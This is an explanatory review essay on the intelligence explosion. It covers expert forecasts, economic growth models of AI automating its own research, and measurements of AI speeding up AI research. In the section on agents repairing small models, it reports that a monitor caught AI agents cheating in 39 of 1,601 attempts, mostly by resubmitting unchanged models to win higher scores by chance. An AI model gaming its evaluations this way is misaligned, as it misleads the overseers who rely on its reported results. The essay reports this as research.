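Kurzweil's forecasting method is good, but his assessment of his own record is not. Nine volunteers rated predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, and 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", while an investigation he commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by the 42% because many of the predictions were specific. They advise readers to trust his trend lines more than his judgment.

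They also examined John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. The argument implies no limit on what machines can do, so it has no direct bearing on whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

The final case is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an AI built only to play good chess would still try to improve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it win. Muehlhauser and Salamon used the same reasoning to argue that AI would have a motive to improve itself. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an AI could develop such drives but see no proof that this is likely. They point out that many people don't try to become more rational, and that some turn down careers that would bring them more power. Anyone who claims that AI will improve itself whatever its goals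 must therefore explain why AI would differ from those people.

### The AAAI panel

The most authoritative early verdict on the intelligence explosion came from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned the panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun. After months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

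*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the report does not give that explanation. Its closest thing to evidence is a remark that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a reason not to expect human-level AI soon, but it had no bearing on what would happen afterward.

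Some panelists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds. The request was sensible, but it is in tension with the panel's confidence, because it is hard to know that something is unlikely before defining it. The chairs called their report interim, and AAAI's page about the panel still offers only that report and a set of slides. Horvitz continued the work in another form, a long-running project that Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces back to the panel.

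The Springer volume reprinted the report with two comments. The computer scientist Itamar Arel thought the report reflected frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might well come soon, named deep learning as a promising area, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions." Vinge didn't dispute the skepticism, and he agreed with the panel about the importance of software that helps people collaborate. He said the singularity differs from climate change because more and more people will work toward it, "mostly for happy reasons."

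Arel was right about deep learning. In *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, slides prepared about five years after the panel, Selman wrote that many AI researchers had changed their minds because computers were beginning to see and hear. The core ideas behind the advance dated from the 1980s but had needed far more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted it and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The panel's skepticism about an explosion has not been refuted, but some of the best-informed people in AI failed to foresee their field's most important development of the next few years.

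### What AI authors expect

Larger surveys have since replaced the judgment of a small committee. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents were asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

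| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is this argument broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress over ten times faster in under five years? | About even (41–60%) |
| Will global technological progress be dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence? | 20% |
| Within 30 years? | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years? | 10% |
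| Within 30 years? | 60% |

These answers favor Chalmers, who allowed decades for the step to superintelligence, over Yudkowsky, who expected weeks or hours. They are weaker evidence for an explosion than they appear, since AI could become vastly better in 30 years through steady growth. The first question also gave respondents an argument for an explosion but none against it.

The medians were the same as in a similar 2016 survey, except for the last, which rose from 50% to 60%. But between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. They apparently took the new systems as evidence about when such AI would arrive but not about what it would do afterward, which was reasonable because ChatGPT did not design its successor.

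The wording of a question can change a forecast more than years of progress in AI do. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. The typical forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named the year and asked for the probability. Answers to a vaguer question about an intelligence explosion are unlikely to be more stable.

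Selection bias seems to be a smaller problem. Only 15% of those contacted took part, but the invitation was vague about the topic, and every participant was offered $50 or a donation to charity. Just 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so the sample was not full of enthusiasts, but most respondents had also not thought about the question at length.

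The respondents have not been especially good at predicting their own field. In 2022 they gave even odds that AI could write simple Python programs by around 2027, although language models were already doing so. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which put the mathematics in the 2040s at the earliest. AI was doing both mathematical tasks by 2026.

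Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, were more skeptical still. Their records usually come from questions that resolve within a year or two. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that a group of them, asked after a 2022 tournament, gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8% chance that the world economy would by then have grown more than 15% in a single year. But their skill on short-range political and economic questions did not carry over to AI. During the tournament they had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025.

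A second AAAI panel reported in March 2025 that 76% of the 475 people who answered its survey thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold this view and still expect an intelligence explosion from some other kind of AI.

### Interviews inside and outside the laboratories

Interviews can show why people hold their views, which surveys rarely do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed in August and September 2025. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The questions covered whether AI would automate AI research, what might limit it, whether companies would release such systems, and what governments should do.

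Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least eleven did both. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

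In the interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. One academic said that anyone who raised such themes at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. The interviews can't show how much of the insiders' view comes from inside knowledge and how much from what they were already inclined to believe.

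Field and colleagues' sample makes it harder to draw conclusions about expert opinion. They found ten participants through professional contacts and recommendations, and most of the others through papers and workshops on related subjects. They did seek out dissenters, and they make no claim about a consensus. Their definition of an intelligence explosion is also ambiguous. It describes AI that improves its successors "faster and better than the last time", but calls the result exponential growth. A participant who agreed that an explosion was possible might have meant either exponential growth or something faster.

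### Whether optimists or skeptics did better

Few skeptics have given dates, since they can predict "not soon" or "never" without one. The table lists some forecasts from both sides that are specific enough to compare with events.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: by about 2000, a computer will pass for human 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation | 1950 | Came true in the mid-2020s |
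| Dartmouth organizers: a significant advance in one summer | 1955 | Decades too early |
| Dreyfus: digital computers may be near their limit | 1965 | Wrong |
| Josh Hall, AI researcher: AI will be replacing scientists within a decade | 2011 | Had not happened by 2021 |
| Superforecasters: a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | It happened |
| AI authors: even odds of publishable theorems in the 2040s at the earliest | 2023 | Happened by 2026 |

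For roughly the first sixty years, people who expected AI soon were usually wrong. Since deep learning became widespread, the larger errors have more often been on the skeptical side. They include Modis's ceilings and Hanson's dismissal of learning from raw data. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029 now looks slightly cautious, at least for short conversations. These are only a few well-known forecasts, and a different selection would change the details. But anyone who discounts a forecast today because AI has always disappointed is relying on a pattern that has not held since the early 2010s.

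The optimists' recent success is a reason to take their dates for new abilities more seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about an intelligence explosion. People who correctly predicted the Olympiad medal had years of published test results to learn from and could check their guesses against each new model. Nobody has had such feedback on predictions about what happens once AI does all of its own research.

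## What growth models say an explosion would require

There is no track record for what happens after AI takes over its own research, so some researchers have turned to economics, which has long studied how research effort becomes progress. Yudkowsky called for explicit models in 2013, and most of the current ones date from 2025 and 2026. In these models, whether AI would set off an explosion depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress compared with how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

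### Jones's equation

Most of the models start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. This growing difficulty is one of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting an explosion.

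The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, or δ L^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which increased the supply of researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research and the total computing power C stays fixed, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

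dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Progress therefore accelerates only if each improvement adds enough researchers to outweigh the greater difficulty of the remaining problems.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the factor is 0.87, so doublings get shorter. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8 instead, the factor is 1.15 and doublings get longer. The table gives the total time in months if the first doubling takes 6 months.

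| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32 times | 23 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 35 | 60 | 121 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 43 | 120 | 605 |
| No limit | infinite | 46 | never | never |

The 46 months come from a general formula. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes s times as long as the one before, with s below 1, then infinitely many doublings take a total of D/(1−s). The curve rises without limit as it approaches that time, where it has a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this.

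The letter r means different things in these papers. Tom Davidson and his co-authors use it for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.33 in the accelerating case above. Ord uses it for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 in the same case. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but other values of r mean different things in each. If λ is 1, an r of 3 means that each doubling takes 63% as long as the last in Davidson's notation and 25% as long in Ord's. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, r is the baseline rate of research, which has no effect on whether progress accelerates in the simplest version of the model.

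### Estimates of the returns

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort, the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it before AI does any research, because in a period of steady growth the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. If software efficiency doubled every 9 months while the number of researchers doubled every 12, the returns would be 12/9, or 1.33.

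Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collect such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask whether better software alone could drive an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Their main evidence is the research group Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2022, with the number of researchers in the field as the measure of effort.

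| Technology | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, computing power needed for training | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error, amount of experience needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 |

For algorithms in general, they divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives returns of 4, an estimate they advise treating with particular caution.

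None of these figures covers everything that improves an AI system. Eth and Davidson think better use of models after their main training could raise the returns up to twofold, and new capabilities could double them again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some of the progress may have depended on that growth. They set out to study a world with a fixed stock of chips, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2, which includes the threshold.

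Davidson and Tom Houlden make the adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Adjustment | Estimate after it |
|---|---|
| Start from the image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
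| No larger scale of hardware on which to find new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns decline before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The fall from 3 to 1.7, for example, comes from an OpenAI study of image recognition that held performance fixed and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of 9. Other steps are judgments, and the conclusion can depend on a single one. Without the step from 2.8 to 4, the same calculation ends at about 0.8, and progress would slow down.

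Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around their estimate and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. That probability is the share of the range above 1 on a logarithmic scale. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they put little faith in its specific numbers.

Their best-known result is a probability of about 60% that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year. They assume that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a middle value of 8. At a constant 8 times the old pace, a year would bring eight years of software progress. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so this counts as four years of progress overall, which exceeds the three-year threshold without any further acceleration. With their middle values, each doubling at first takes only about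 3% less time than the last.

They also assume a ceiling on software progress, between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can do all AI research. They estimate this range by comparing the computation that training such an AI might take with the computation in a human lifetime of learning, then guessing how far human learning is from the best possible. As software approaches the ceiling, returns fall in a straight line to zero. Returns that start at 1.2 fall below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and progress then continues without accelerating.

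Progress could also be rapid without accelerating. Eth and Davidson work through a case with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. How much a shortage of chips would slow them depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of researchers relative to computing power rises by 1%, companies use σ% more computing power per researcher. The two are good substitutes if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, each is of little use without the other, like trucks and drivers.

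*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion requires in each case. The table gives these conditions in Jones's notation, where γ is the weight of computing power in research.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Result with λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | Progress accelerates |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ)λ > β | Progress slows if γ is one half |
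| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Progress slows |

If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advanced. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1 and give thinking and computing equal weight. In the worked case, that assumption alone raises the factor for each doubling from 0.87 to 1.15.

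Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes its staff, its wages, how much computing power it used and the price of that power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On these figures σ is 2.58, so an explosion is possible.

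But models also grew, and an experiment on a small model that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a 2024 model. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second specification, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

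The two specifications therefore give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This also holds the number of large experiments constant, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to compare. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts experiments at 90% of research and development computing and final training runs at 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,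 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson suggest ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, AI researchers could choose and design experiments better, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu's second specification addresses the first suggestion. If better software makes the largest models more capable in the same proportion as it reduces the computing power each experiment needs, a company can run no more experiments at the level of the largest models than before. Extrapolating from models a thousandth of the size gives a company a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this is a one-time gain. To keep progress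 accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

Computing power would probably not stay fixed for years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy where progress in one field of research helps other fields and higher output funds more research. Progress can then accelerate across these fields even if it would slow down in each field on its own.

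Suppose that 1% better software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and that 1% better hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. If only one field improves, its percentage growth rate falls, because its speed rises by less than its level. If both improve by 1%, the speed of each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds the same effect among rival companies that learn from one another's advances, so the industry as a whole can pass the threshold for accelerating growth while every company remains below it.

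Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, simulated growth became infinite within six years. The result illustrates how links between fields can add up to a large effect even when each is weak. But it depends on full automation of software research, which has not happened, and feedback loops through factories and investment take longer than those through software.

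### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Writing L = CA also assumes that enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks, all necessary. AI can improve by doing its current tasks with less computing power, which he calls efficiency, or by learning to do tasks that only people could do before, which he calls capability.

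An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. The returns to each kind of improvement must exceed 1.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, and combines this with three estimates based on training. Together they imply that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

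He measures capability with METR's time horizons. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting returns are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This figure depends on the assumptions that METR's 96 tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research, and that the time a task takes a person determines whether AI can do it. But choosing a promising research question, for example, may take an expert only minutes and still be among the last tasks that AI masters.

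When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges of all his inputs, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. His more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. His model leaves out the computing power for experiments and training, so it cannot produce the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied.

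Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by multiplying the strengths of the links in the feedback loop. They take the returns to research as 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. They infer from the effect of training compute on that index that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capability by 0.065 points. Each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% or so for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their rough estimate from reported speed-ups among engineers is 9%, which is below the threshold but rising.

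The estimates by Forethought and by Tadepalli suggest returns slightly above the threshold, while Cunningham and colleagues find the whole loop below it. These results disagree less than they seem to, because Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already replaced human researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask how much AI helps researchers now. A loop that is below the threshold today could pass it as AI takes over more of the work.

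### The time each round takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better program immediately sped up the search for the next one. In practice, a better system helps only after its developers have trained it, tested it and put it to work. The time this takes is the generation time, and Ord showed that it has to approach zero for growth to have a vertical asymptote.

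Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. If growth is continuous, so that dA/dt = A² with time in months, capability becomes infinite after one month. If capability instead grows in monthly rounds, each adding the square of the current level, it reaches 2 after one month, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and exceeds 10 trillion after six months. This is faster than any exponential growth, but capability is finite at every date because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

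Ord proves that a vertical asymptote occurs only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time and their combined gains have no limit. If the rounds take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/4 month and so on, infinitely many fit into two months, and a gain of just one point per round is enough to produce an asymptote. If they take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month, 1/4 month and so on, their total length has no limit, so no gain per round, however large, produces an asymptote.

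Some continuous equations also produce this intermediate kind of growth. If dA/dt equals A times its logarithm, A eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord found that Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because infinite knowledge is hard to explain in a finite world.

Eth and Davidson argued that training runs could keep getting shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, developers could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of 10 to build a more capable model. Ord accepts that rounds could become much shorter but thinks their length is highly unlikely to approach zero. Changing the software around a model takes seconds, but a new training method takes months and a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. Developers soon run out of quick changes if the slow ones do not follow.

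Growth could still be enormous if rounds had a minimum length. In the accelerating case from the first table, if each doubling is one round and each round takes at least a month, software is about a million times as efficient by month 46, when the original equation reaches infinity.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a related speed limit. In the earlier example, with a 5% loss and a 7% boost from AI's help, each development cycle multiplies small gains by at most 7/5. If a cycle takes six months, a small gain needs at least a year to double, however much a company spends on staff and chips.

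Ord's result also limits what anyone can learn from measurements. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the one after, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, it would never reach a vertical asymptote, though many economic models would imply one from those three months of growth. Whether an asymptote exists depends on how growth behaves at all higher levels of capability, so data from a limited period can be evidence for or against one but cannot settle the question. Most estimates also put the returns close to the threshold, where small measurement errors are enough to reverse the answer.

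### What the models do not measure

In most of these models, A is the efficiency of software. Ord points out that explosive growth in A is therefore an explosion of efficiency, or of labor, and that nobody has yet modeled an explosion of intelligence. An unlimited supply of researchers at today's level of intelligence would transform research, but it would not be what Good described. Ord suggests that an efficiency explosion may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. If so, the models could understate the explosion, by an amount that can't be determined from them.

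Intelligence itself is hard to put into the equation for two reasons. First, people disagree about what it is, and some researchers would define it as how efficiently a system learns rather than what it can do. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign to the ranks. That choice can change whether growth looks exponential, as Chalmers found with his own argument. Changing the scale doesn't always remove a vertical asymptote, because if a quantity becomes infinite at a certain date, so does its logarithm.

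Other changes of scale make the asymptote disappear. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some kind of task, that time would become infinite, but its success rate would only reach 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, which a system could achieve even if it learned slowly or lacked creativity.

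Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their model, between the narrow ability to improve algorithms, which feeds back into AI research, and the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ability could accelerate by itself because algorithms are easy to check. Broad abilities may depend on data that no algorithm can supply. If so, AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient without a matching gain in most other work.

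## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

When the Springer volume appeared, AI contributed almost nothing to AI research, so nobody could measure its contribution. Since 2025, AI companies and outside testers have published experiments, surveys and internal records. These are relevant to three claims that people often confuse: that AI helps with AI research, that it makes the research faster overall, and that the speed-up compounds, with each generation of AI further raising the pace of work on the next. AI can help without speeding up research much. If it took over a task that fills a tenth of a researcher's day, the researcher would work only about 11% faster. AI could also speed up research without the gains compounding, for example by doubling the pace once and never raising it again.

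### Agents that repair small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The language models were small and open, with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents read one another's results before trying again. The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test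 closed half the gap. A method scored zero overall if it made no progress on at least one test, or if it damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

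Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas of their own. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence that agents can search through methods on a scale people can't match, at about $4 an hour for each agent against $150 for a researcher.

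In a second, fairer comparison, thirty runs started from a human idea and thirty from the agents' own, and both groups did about equally well. The agents apparently did not need a person to tell them where to start on these faults, though people had chosen the faults and the tests.

A monitoring system also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In a self-improving system, this would raise the recorded scores without improving the system.

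One smaller experiment came closer to an AI working on its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The work made the stronger model better behaved but not better at research, so it could not start a feedback loop.

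### Choosing what to study

An agent repairing a known fault can find out within an hour whether its idea worked, but checking whether a question is worth studying takes longer. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected judging questions to be harder to automate than repairing faults, and test results so far match that expectation.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. An AI model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose raters felt confident. They estimate that other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and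 guessing would give 50%.

On 92 pairs, random guessing would score at least 60% about once in 25 tries. Fable 5 was also the best of many models, so even its result is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Greater general ability had therefore not visibly improved this kind of judgment.

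The researchers' judgments are also an unreliable standard to test against. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had to discard the contested cases to get a usable test, and the preferences the researchers shared might still be wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025 in four research areas. The models took up the same tasks as the human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success. The proposals least like any human paper did worst, which counts against the possibility that the models had found good directions that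 people had missed.

One result from Anthropic points the other way. *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher, working with Claude, took a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the percentages can't show who has better judgment in general. The rise is more informative, provided the judge did not favor newer Claude models, but it covers only small decisions within a session, not the choice of a research program.

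*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. If so, counting papers or finished projects would overstate how much AI had helped with research that is hard to check.

### Developers with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure a speed-up is to randomize when people may use AI. In early 2025, METR did this with 16 experienced programmers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each of 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers felt that it had made them faster.

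The trial tested ordinary software work with the tools of early 2025, so the 19% figure does not show how much AI speeds up or slows down AI research today. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed will matter for longer, because most later estimates rely on similar self-assessments.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) reported the following February that the results were unreliable. As AI tools improved, many more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without them, which made randomized trials harder to run. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered.

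METR then ran a survey and reported in May 2026 that respondents typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them 3 times as fast. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value, which makes sense if people spend some of the time they save on things that were not worth doing before. Because developers in the 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, even the lower figure needs support from something other than self-reports.

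### From lines of code to research speed

AI companies' own records don't rely on people to judge their own productivity. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

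In July, METR calculated what eight times as much code would imply for research. In one standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time on code, their total output is multiplied by the square root of the increase in code, √8, or about 2.8. All the models METR tried gave more than 2, but each assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If the new code took twice as many lines to do the same work, the useful increase would be fourfold, and the square-root formula would give 2.

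In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had judged an earlier survey of the company's staff to be weak evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

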